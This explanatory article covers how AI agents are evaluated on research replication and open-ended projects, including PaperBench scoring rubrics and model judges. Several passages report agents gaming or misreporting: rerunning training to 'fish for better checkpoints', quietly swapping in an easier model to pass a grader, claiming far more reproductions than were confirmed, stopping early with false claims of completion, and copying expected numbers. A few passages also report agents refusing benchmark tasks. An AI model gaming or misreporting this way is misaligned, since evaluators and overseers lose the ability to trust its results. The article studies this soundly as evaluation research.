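# Research replication and open-ended projects as tests of advanced AI capability

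## From exam questions to multi-day projects

Evaluators test AI models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and for years most benchmarks consisted of questions, such as multiple-choice items or short coding problems with known answers. The companies that build the most advanced models, and the outside groups that check them, now also set projects. An AI system may have to reproduce the experiments in a published machine-learning paper, make a model train faster, or work on a research question for several days and report a finding. Human specialists would need days or longer for the same work, and evaluators can compare their results with the AI's.

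An AI model that takes on such a project is called an agent. It has tools such as a code editor, a terminal and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models). It writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next, often for hours without human intervention.

### Why evaluators watch AI research

Most of the projects come from AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) explains why automating this work worries people. It reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI companies, government and academics. As AI systems do more of the research, humans understand and check less of it. The research also speeds up, which leaves less time to notice a new ability or a fault before the next model arrives.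 In the worst case, the gains compound as better AI builds better AI in ever shorter cycles. The participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, though most accepted that it could happen and that preparation should start now.

AI progress has already begun to accelerate somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the developer Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate, which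 is one good reason to want tests they can run themselves.

Evaluators want to know that a model is close to being able to run a research laboratory before it can do so, so they test for smaller abilities that should appear first. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (the safety document published with the model) describes one group of the company's 2025 tests as steps that a highly autonomous model should manage before it becomes dangerous. Developers' safety policies attach precautions to some of the more difficult steps. Anthropic, for example, judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold for automated AI R&D in the company's policy.

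OpenAI sorts its hacking challenges by the skill they demand, into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and gives a model 12 attempts at each challenge. o3-mini solved 61% of the high-school set and 21% of each of the harder two. Later in 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that o3 solved 89%, 68% and 59%. That left little room for improvement on the high-school set but plenty on the professional one.

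Tasks can also be ranked by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR team timed people with the relevant expertise on each task, then worked out how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to one half. METR has since had to extend its set of tasks. In November 2026 it added some that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

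### What became of the interview questions

A test stops being useful once models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. This is called saturation, and it happens quickly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

A model can answer many job interview questions correctly and still fail at engineering tasks, as GPT-4o did. OpenAI tested its own models on 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from the bank it uses to hire research engineers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists scores of 95% on the coding problems and 61% on the multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o, though the coding score used a lenient standard that counted a problem as solved if any one of 100 attempts was right. On a selection of machine-learning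 engineering tasks from METR, the same model failed all ten trials.

Early in 2025, o3-mini solved 92% of the interview coding problems with a single attempt each, a better result than 95% in a hundred tries. o3 and o4-mini then came close to a perfect score. OpenAI wrote that the set seemed saturated, but cautioned that an interview question represents about an hour of work, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. The better of the two models scored 24% on PaperBench, where agents replicate published papers. By December 2025, the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* no longer included the interview set among OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement. Three of the four remaining tests have the agent do a piece of work: changes to OpenAI's own code, data-science competitions, and PaperBench. The fourth is still named as a question set, OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

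When a developer's tests become too easy for its models, the developer has to judge the models by other means. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by then, so the company based its judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. That is weak evidence for concluding that the risk is very low.

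### A question beside a project

A research-engineer interview might include a question like this one, which is invented because OpenAI's come from an internal bank. A network's error keeps falling on the data it trains on but has begun to rise on data held back for checking. Which of four changes should the engineer try first? A model needs some textbook knowledge and a few seconds to answer, because someone else has already run the experiment, recognised the problem and narrowed the possible remedies to four.

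*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. An agent receives 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from bulk text. Without internet access, it has to invent a technique that scores better. Its result is compared with that of a human paper on a technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which the first models tested had never seen. The agent has to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide whether to continue.

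OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better-looking number. The transcripts show that both had recognised the effect; Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Either model would very likely answer an exam question about random noise correctly, but the exam would not show how the model handles noise when a project is failing and it has to report a result.

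Planning and budgeting also show up only in projects. A *Nature* news article, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), describes how Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton gave an agent the research questions of two papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The agent handled the engineering well. It ran several hundred experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, which few would have predicted from GPT-4o's results in 2024. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. Question sets can't separate engineering skill from planning and budgeting, because they don't require an agent to manage a budget or revisit earlier decisions.

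Projects still test only part of AI R&D. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They note that current benchmarks deal mainly with software engineering and do little to test judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories, and makes a similar complaint. Fine-tuning a small model, for example, is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

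Scores also overstate usefulness for more ordinary reasons. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to the test. When their organisation graded models on its staff's regular tasks, by the standards it applies to people, the leading models averaged 65%.

### Three kinds of project, four parts

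Evaluators use three kinds of project. In a replication, the agent rebuilds the results of a published study, as in PaperBench. In an engineering project, it tries to improve a metric such as training speed or test accuracy as much as it can, as in METR's RE-Bench. In research with no fixed metric, it works on an open question and people judge the answer. Kapoor's group had the researchers who wrote the two original papers judge the agent's work, and they gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

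Each of these projects has four parts, which the following sections cover in order: the starting materials, the resources, the grading, and the comparison with humans. Changing any of them can change the score even when the model stays the same.

The starting materials are whatever the agent has at the outset, such as a paper, a dataset or a working program to improve. The main danger here is contamination, which means that the model saw the solution in training or can find it online. Between building InnovationEval and writing it up, Owen and Bye gained access to newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of all by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. They put most of that score down to memory. (It still fell short of the paper's result, so knowing the answer was not enough to carry it out.)

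The resources are time, computing power and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model, which provides its tools, instructions and memory and sets the rules for when it continues or stops. Scaffolds can greatly affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI recorded 39% for o3-mini with one scaffold and 61% with another it had built for editing files and debugging. The two versions of the model differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

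Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade automatically, but an automatic check can pass a project that is incomplete. In one OpenAI task, the agent had to set up a server that answers requests using the language model Mistral 7B. o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic grader, but when staff read the transcripts, they found major parts missing, and in several runs the agent had quietly substituted an easier model. OpenAI did not count those runs as passes. Outsiders often cannot check runs in the same way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

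The human comparison is usually an expert baseline, meaning the result specialists get on the same task under stated conditions. It is rarely a single number. For a test on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions. The median scientist scored 42%, and the consensus of the group scored 54%. Only one of the models tested, a version of o3 with web access and no training to refuse requests, scored at least 42%, and it scored below 54%. Whether it matched the experts therefore depended on which figure was used. That test had short questions with known answers. For a project that lasts a week, the evaluator must also decide how long the experts get, what equipment they use, and whether they start from the same code as the agent.

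## Replicating a published paper from scratch

Replicating a paper from scratch means rebuilding its code and results without using the authors' code. The best-known test of this is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which uses 20 papers selected for talks or spotlight presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The papers cover 12 topics, and a specialist would need at least several days to replicate any one of them.

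### One attempt, step by step

The agent starts with the paper, instructions, and a short document in which the paper's authors clarify ambiguous points. In the 2025 tests it also had a computer with one A10 (a mid-range graphics processor), a web browser, $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's paid services, and 12 hours. It never sees the rubric, the weighted list of requirements used for grading, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter.

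The agent writes all the code itself. It may search the web and install standard software packages, but it may not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication of the paper. Starace and colleagues listed the forbidden sites for each paper, searched the agents' logs for them and reviewed the hits by hand. They found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

The agent has to hand in a folder of code with a single script that runs every experiment. The evaluators copy the folder to a clean machine and run the script, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off numbers it typed in by hand as results. The time limit was 12 hours, but the scripts from the 2025 tests finished in five and a half minutes on average, so few of them can have contained serious training runs.

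Then a model judge (a language model that grades work against a rubric) checks each of the 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent met. An agent that scores 50% has usually done part of the work on most papers, rather than replicated half of them.

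### From 21% to 93%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, scoring 21.0% on a simple scaffold. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. In the logs, every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming either to have finished or to have hit a problem it couldn't solve. No agent planned how to use its limited time. A second scaffold, which prevented early stopping, raised o1's score to 24.4%. Machine-learning PhDs still overtook o1 on a subset of the papers after working for more than a day.

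PaperBench scores have risen a lot since then. The newsletter Coding Beauty reported 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In Alibaba's own testing, Qwen3.8-Max also reproduced a research paper's results and then improved on them, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. Scores this high leave PaperBench little room to separate the best models.

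It is hard to tell how much of the rise from 21 to 93 comes from better models, because people run PaperBench in several versions. Starace and colleagues estimated that a full 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, plus $66 per paper for grading. They therefore also released a cheaper version, Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code but nobody reruns it. On the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Its scores on the two versions correlated only weakly across papers (r = 0.48), so a good Code-Dev score is fairly weak evidence that the experiments would have worked.

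Later users have cut costs in other ways. OpenAI ran only ten of the papers when it tested GPT-5.2-Codex. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports results on Code-Dev, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the least accurate judge model that Starace and colleagues tried. Alibaba's 93.0 is comparable to the original 21.0% only if the company ran the full test, including rerunning the code and checking the results.

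### Working from the authors' code and data

A PaperBench agent gets a paper but no code. Other evaluators provide more, and the difficulty depends heavily on how much. The easiest task is reproducing from materials, which means rerunning a study with the code and data its authors supplied. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, the agent reruns a paper's released code to recover results that the evaluators already know. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that recent models have effectively saturated it. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its builders could get to work, so an agent that installs the right software and reads the output carefully should succeed.

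In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 economics articles. Earlier large checks had covered dozens or hundreds. Economics journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, which contains the code and data behind an article. The team downloaded every available package since 2000 from the five top-ranked general-interest journals. The model reran the calculations, compared the results with the published numbers, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

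A flag can come from a slip in an appendix table or from the model misunderstanding the code, so the flags don't give an error rate for economics. Schwartz and colleagues treat the reproduction step partly as a check on the model's understanding, and they describe the figures as provisional, especially for appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. The later steps of the workflow are in some ways more impressive because the model goes beyond the original articles, though a replication benchmark would give no credit for this work. In 496 articles, the model made a calculation more than ten times faster at similar or better accuracy. In 1,908 articles, it tested what happens when one unit of data is removed, and in 963 of those a reported estimate changed by more than 100%. It also proposed an extension of the analysis in 923 articles.

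### Working from a claim and whatever the authors released

Salunkhe and colleagues tested the effect of how much material is released with a paper. They sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, into three groups. In the first, the code, data and trained model are all available. In the second, the trained model is missing, so the agent has to train it. In the third, there is no code, so the agent has to implement the method from the paper's description, much as in PaperBench.

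For each paper, the team chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a paper that presents a way to tune a model linking images and text, for example, the agent has to reach the reported accuracy of 79.42%, within a tolerance, on a particular set of satellite images. The agent gets the paper, links to whatever the authors released, the number to reach and up to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. A model judge then traces the agent's number back to the run that produced it.

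Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, on 100 papers, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall. It reproduced 41% of the papers when everything was available, 27% when it had to train the model, and 12% when it had to write the code. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on that last group, with 15%. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, which partly explains why these figures are low for late 2026. The strongest models would presumably do better, but these results don't show by how much.

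The choice of agents can't fully explain the gap between 41% here and the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench. Salunkhe and colleagues confirmed that the files existed, but they did not select papers whose code was known to run, and each agent had to set up its software on machines unlike those used for the original papers. On seven papers, the settings in the released model files differed from those in the paper. Fifty-eight of the 73 successful runs used the original main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones, so it usually makes sense to run working code when it exists.

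Agents rarely ran out of computing time, and the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget. The most common agent error, found in 63 of the 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs, when the agent had to rebuild something, it compared the rebuilt part with a number from the paper before using much computing time. Agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when it had 27.

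### Working from a paper with one figure missing

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 smaller tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. In each task, a program removes one results figure from a paper, and the agent has to run experiments that regenerate it. The agent gets 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 graphics processor, which is far too little for many of the original experiments, so the instructions ask for the most faithful scaled-down version. The agent therefore has to decide what it can shrink without losing the point of the experiment, as people do when they replicate work from a richer laboratory.

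The team trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks, all from machine-learning papers, and tested it on the other 68, which came from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Faraday is a small model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It plans the experiments and delegates all the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, a model with an estimated 5 trillion parameters. The team compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5 working alone in Codex.

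Faraday beat both Claude and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the held-out tasks, which is the better measure. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. These margins are modest, but GPT-5.5 does the programming both with Faraday and alone, so the gain over GPT-5.5 alone comes from a much smaller model deciding what it should do. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times barely narrowed the gap. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.5 only by itself would have underestimated what it could do under better direction.

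Faraday may owe some of its lead to having learned the judge's preferences, because the same kind of model judge supplied both its reward in training and its score in testing. Falck and colleagues showed 11 experts sets of three attempts without saying which agent had made them, and in 71% of 41 rankings the experts put Faraday above both rivals. But the team had picked only cases in which the judge already placed Faraday well ahead. The experts usually agreed with the judge's clearest verdicts, but their rankings don't show which agent they would prefer on an average task.

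The transcripts help to show what the judge was rewarding, though the team again chose the most flattering ones. One task concerns Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring and then applies them to new crafting tasks. Faraday ran the exploration phase and carried the skills over. In its best attempt, Claude wrote a library of finished skills that already solved the new tasks, so the experiment no longer tested learning. Another task concerns an early type of recurrent network that learns precise timing. Training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a saved version that happened to show it. GPT-5.5's and Claude's plots might both have looked fine to someone who saw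 nothing else.

### Why the best agent fully reproduced only 14% on PaperBenchX

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by a team from UniPat AI and Peking University, tested ten agents on 93 papers. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of them, and 71 of the papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. Despite its name, the test is not a new edition of OpenAI's PaperBench. Its papers come from fields such as antenna design, photonics (the engineering of light), chemistry, materials science and robotics, and the agent gets a specification of the experiment and the specialist simulation software as well as the paper.

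The 14% is low in large part because Wu and colleagues counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent earned more than 90% of the available credit. By average credit, which PaperBench reports, the ten agents scored from 28% to 59%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. An agent can earn most of the credit on nearly every paper and still fully reproduce almost none, so the 14% is not directly comparable to a PaperBench percentage.

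Still, 59% is well below 93%, and the gap comes from the nature of the work. Outside machine learning, a program that runs without errors may be simulating the wrong thing. To reproduce an antenna paper, the agent has to build the antenna in an electromagnetic simulator, choose the boundary conditions, and judge whether the results have converged. Agents have been trained on far more machine-learning code than code of this kind. Their average credit ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so the overall figure depends a good deal on the mix of fields.

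Agents lost the most credit at the last stage, where they had to produce evidence that the paper's claim holds. Average credit was 63% for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validating the result. Of the 304 attempts that earned at least 80% at both earlier stages, only 53 passed overall. On one task, about a component that passes light from a fibre into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full credit for running the simulation and 42% for validation. As in PaperBench, the evaluators reran everything on a clean machine, but here it had no internet access. A claim that a simulation had settled earned no credit unless the rerun produced a record of it.

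Taking more turns (rounds of action and response) did not make up for a bad start. Fable 5.1 scored 58% with an average of 113 turns, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 373 and scored 45%. Refusals and the choice of judge also affect the ranking. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refused 12 to 14% of the tasks, and the evaluators substituted Claude Opus 5's work on those, so the Fable scores are partly Opus 5's. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the ten contestants.

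The tasks are possible. Before each task was admitted, a specialist reproduced the experiment within the resource limits, and two others reviewed it. However, this does not show how well a specialist new to the paper would do within the median time limit of seven hours.

### Why replication is a bounded test

In every version of replication, the paper's authors have already done the hardest part of the research. They chose a question, thought of a method, discarded the approaches that failed and designed the experiments that persuaded reviewers. Some benchmarks leave more of these decisions to the agent. In FIRE-Bench, the agent gets a broad question from a machine-learning paper and has to rediscover the finding. *NatureBench* (2026) describes a test in which the agent tackles a paper's scientific problem in its own way and evaluators compare its result with the paper's, so the agent can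 do better than the paper. In a replication, the highest possible mark is for matching the authors' result. An agent may therefore beat human experts on speed, cost or completeness, but it can't show that it does better research than they do.

The answer is also known, and the agent can usually see it. The PaperBench agent is given the paper's results, and Wu and colleagues likewise left the published values visible and hid only the tolerances. Seeing the results makes bugs much easier to find. If the paper reports 79% and the agent's code reaches 40%, something is wrong, and the successful runs in the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues used the published numbers to catch such errors. A scientist doing original work has no such signal, so when her experiment comes out badly, she has to decide whether the code or the idea is wrong. But an agent that can see the answer can also adjust an experiment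 until it gives the expected number. Salunkhe and colleagues found nine runs that only repeated a number the paper's authors had included in their files.

Replication can be harder when authors leave out details. PaperBench asks the original authors to fill the gaps, but Starace and colleagues found that the original code was often incomplete or had bugs, and would not earn a perfect score. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each experiment required, and could take the figure directly from only 20 of 100 papers. Human researchers have the same trouble. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long effort in which a researcher replicated 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

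An agent may fall short because of its own mistakes, problems with the paper or chance. In 76 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues analysed, the agent carried out the right experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. No human had tried those reproductions on the same machines, so the team could not separate the agent's mistakes from ordinary variation between runs. A perfect score may be impossible on some papers, and the highest achievable score is probably lower on tests where nobody has confirmed that the papers can be reproduced.

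### Papers that the model has already seen

Contamination is difficult to avoid in replication benchmarks because published papers, and often their code, end up in training data. Nearly all the PaperBench papers have code online. The rules forbid agents from opening that code in a browser, but a model may still remember it from training. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for this to matter yet, but warned that it might inflate the scores of later models. One such later model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 88.8 and has training data up to January 2026, about a year and a half after the conference where the papers were presented.

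It is unclear how much the agents' memory of published papers contributes to their results. In the Replica tests, every agent did worse on newer papers, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But newer papers also tend to need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down to fit in an hour. Falck and colleagues suggest both explanations, and their data don't separate the two.

They also argue that contamination matters less here than it seems. A model may have seen the finished figure, but nobody recorded the false starts and small decisions that produced it, so the model must still work through the process itself. This is a fair point about recent and obscure papers, but it is weaker for well-known ones. Replica includes the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique for keeping networks from memorising their training examples, and programmers have been posting implementations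 and troubleshooting advice for more than a decade.

GPT-6 Astra's attempt at InnovationEval showed that memory gives an agent only a head start. The size of the head start varies from paper to paper.

Benchmark builders have tried several defences against memorisation. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their test so that anyone can rebuild it each year from new conference papers, though all four agents in the first round were newer than the papers they were tested on. Their papers without released code offer some protection because there is no official code to memorise. Wu and colleagues kept 81 of their 93 tasks private, which protects the grading criteria, but the source papers are public and a model may have read them. The surest protection is to use papers that appeared after a model's training ended, but it lasts only until the next model. Falck and colleagues included three such papers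 in a small trial that allowed up to eight hours and eight powerful graphics processors per task. Faraday beat Claude on five of the eight tasks, but with only one run each, this is weak evidence.

### What a perfect score would mean

An agent that scored 100% on the full version of PaperBench, using papers it had never seen, could turn an incomplete description into working experiments and keep a long project on course without help. That is a large part of an AI laboratory's daily work. A company with such an agent could try a competitor's published method soon after the paper appeared, and journals could check submissions on the scale of the economics study. Starace and colleagues go further, suggesting that a high score would indicate a substantial capacity for open-ended research.

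The evidence so far is mixed on that last step. The agent Kapoor's group tested did the engineering well but the research poorly. Falck and colleagues, however, see replication as training for original work, because filling in what a paper omits takes some of the same judgement as designing an experiment. To test this, they had Claude write two variants of each of ten papers, one with the same claim on a different dataset and one with a different claim in the same setting. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20 variants.

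This is less persuasive than it looks. The team never checked the judge against people on such tasks, and the variants still specify what the agent should investigate and what it should find. The altered claims mostly reverse the original ones. One paper showed that a correction step in Adam, a standard training method, matters at some settings, and the variant states that the step is unnecessary. An agent that reran the experiment honestly might well find that the original paper was right, and it would get less credit under the rubric for not supporting the invented claim. A high score on that variant could come from good research or from a willingness to deliver the expected result.

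Replication benchmarks generally provide little evidence about whether an agent would notice that a paper is wrong. CORE-Bench's builders left out papers they could not reproduce, and Wu and colleagues included a task only after a specialist had reproduced the result. Falck and colleagues chose well-regarded papers, which are mostly sound. They expect that a larger collection would include results that don't hold up, and would therefore need judges able to recognise them and agents that test for them and report them honestly.

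## How rubrics turn a project into a score

A replication attempt ends as a folder of code and output files, and somebody must decide how much of the paper it reproduces. Specialists who graded PaperBench attempts by hand needed tens of hours per paper. A rubric breaks the decision into hundreds of narrow yes-or-no questions. Evaluators can then hand the grading to a language model, but they must decide in advance which kinds of success earn credit.

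### The tree of requirements

Starace and colleagues arranged each PaperBench rubric as a tree. The root is a single goal, to replicate the paper's main contributions, and each level below splits the work into smaller parts. One of the 20 papers presents a reinforcement-learning method called FRE. One branch of its rubric covers setting up the data and training environments, and another covers implementing the methods. The methods branch divides into the parts of the model and ends in specific requirements, called leaves. One leaf requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, so that every reward falls into one of 32 bins. Starace and colleagues kept splitting the work until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check any leaf in under 15 minutes.

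Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

There are three kinds of leaf. For a code leaf, the judge checks whether the source code correctly implements something, such as the 32 bins. For an execution leaf, it checks whether the agent's script ran a particular experiment on the evaluators' clean machine. For a result leaf, it checks whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for instance that removing one component of a forecasting method lowers its score in every setup. Result leaves alone would be enough to establish a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the others so that agents get partial credit and scores rise gradually as models improve.

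Each leaf scores 1 if the submission meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Every branch then gets the weighted mean of the scores directly beneath it:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the branch's n children, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which reflect importance rather than difficulty. The calculation runs from the leaves up to the root, whose score is the paper's replication score. PaperBench's main score is the unweighted average of the replication scores for its 20 papers.

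A leaf's effect on the score therefore depends on which rubric it is in and its position there. The rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, and every paper counts equally, so a leaf in the shortest rubric is worth on average 28 times as much as one in the longest. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves are result leaves, but they can account for a larger share of the score than of the leaf count if they have few siblings.

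### Two submissions that both score 50%

Suppose a paper has two experiments of equal weight, each with three leaves: code written (weight 2), code run (weight 1) and result matched (weight 1). One agent writes correct code for both experiments, but its script crashes while downloading the data, so nothing runs. Another agent ignores the second experiment and fully reproduces the first.

| Leaf | Weight | All the code, no results | Half the results |
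|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: code written | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment 1: code run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment 1: result matched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment 2: code written | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment 2: code run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment 2: result matched | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Replication score** | | **50%** | **50%** |

The agent whose script crashed scores (2×1 + 1×0 + 1×0) / 4 = 0.5 on each experiment, so it scores 0.5 on the paper. The agent that finished one experiment scores 1 on that experiment and 0 on the other, which also averages to 0.5.

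The agent that finished one experiment has confirmed one of the paper's findings. The agent whose script crashed has confirmed none. It might be one corrected line away from confirming both, or its code might contain an error that only a run would reveal. Both agents score 50%, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Other grading rules would give different scores. If the judge graded only the code leaves, the crashed submission would score 100% and the other 50%. If result leaves had a weight of 2 and code leaves a weight of 1, the crashed submission would score 25% and the other 50%. If evaluators counted only papers on which an agent earned more than 90% of the credit, both would score zero.

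PaperBench submissions in 2025 mostly resembled the crashed one. The o1 attempts that averaged 24.4% overall earned 43.3% of the credit on code leaves, 4.5% on execution leaves and 0.0% on result leaves. People also scored lower on the later stages. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs earned 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results.

### How the model judge grades a leaf

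The judge grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the authors' clarifications (some of which the agent never sees), the requirement itself, a few neighbouring requirements for context, and the submission's files. If the files are too long for the judge to read at once, it first ranks them by relevance and keeps the top ten. For a result leaf, the evaluators show the judge only data files that changed after the clean rerun began, so a table of numbers the agent left earlier doesn't count.

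The judge then writes down what it expects a correct solution to look like, describes what it finds in the files, and gives a 0 or a 1 with its reasons. Its instructions are to be strict and to treat anything missing as a failure. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the judge's response.

Grading one submission with o3-mini as the judge takes about 50 million input tokens (words or pieces of words). This costs $66, while Starace and colleagues estimated that a human grader would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. They also tried merging everything below a certain level of the rubric tree into single items, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. Cutting the tree at the third level made grading ten times cheaper and barely changed the total score on the submission they examined, but the method worked badly in other cases they saw.

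### Checking the judge against people

Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval to find out how far they could trust the judge. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some made by altering the original authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. They then compared the judge's marks with their own.

They report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the leaves the judge passed that people also passed, and it falls when the judge is too generous. Recall is the share of the leaves people passed that the judge also passed, and it falls when the judge is too harsh. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Suppose people pass 100 of a submission's leaves and the judge passes 90, including 75 of those 100. Precision is then 75/90, or 0.83, recall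 is 75/100, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.79.

On JudgeEval, o3-mini scored 0.83, and random marking scored 0.49. o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per submission. o3-mini did best on result leaves (0.94), where it mostly compares outputs with the paper's findings, and worse on execution leaves (0.82) and code leaves (0.72).

A judge with these scores gets about one leaf in six wrong. Over hundreds of leaves, mistakes in both directions largely cancel out, so the total can be more accurate than any single mark, but a consistently generous judge will still inflate it. *Idea2Plan* (2025) reports a similar test on research plans, in which the newer model GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937, but every judge wrongly passed more items than it wrongly failed. Human marks are imperfect too. Two people grading the same plans agreed on 88.4% of the questions.

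A judge's mistakes can lower a flawless submission's score but can't raise it. A judge that got one leaf in six wrong would give such a submission about 83%, so the 93.0 reported for Qwen3.8-Max must have come from a judge that was either more accurate than that on good work or more lenient.

### Grading code that nobody has run

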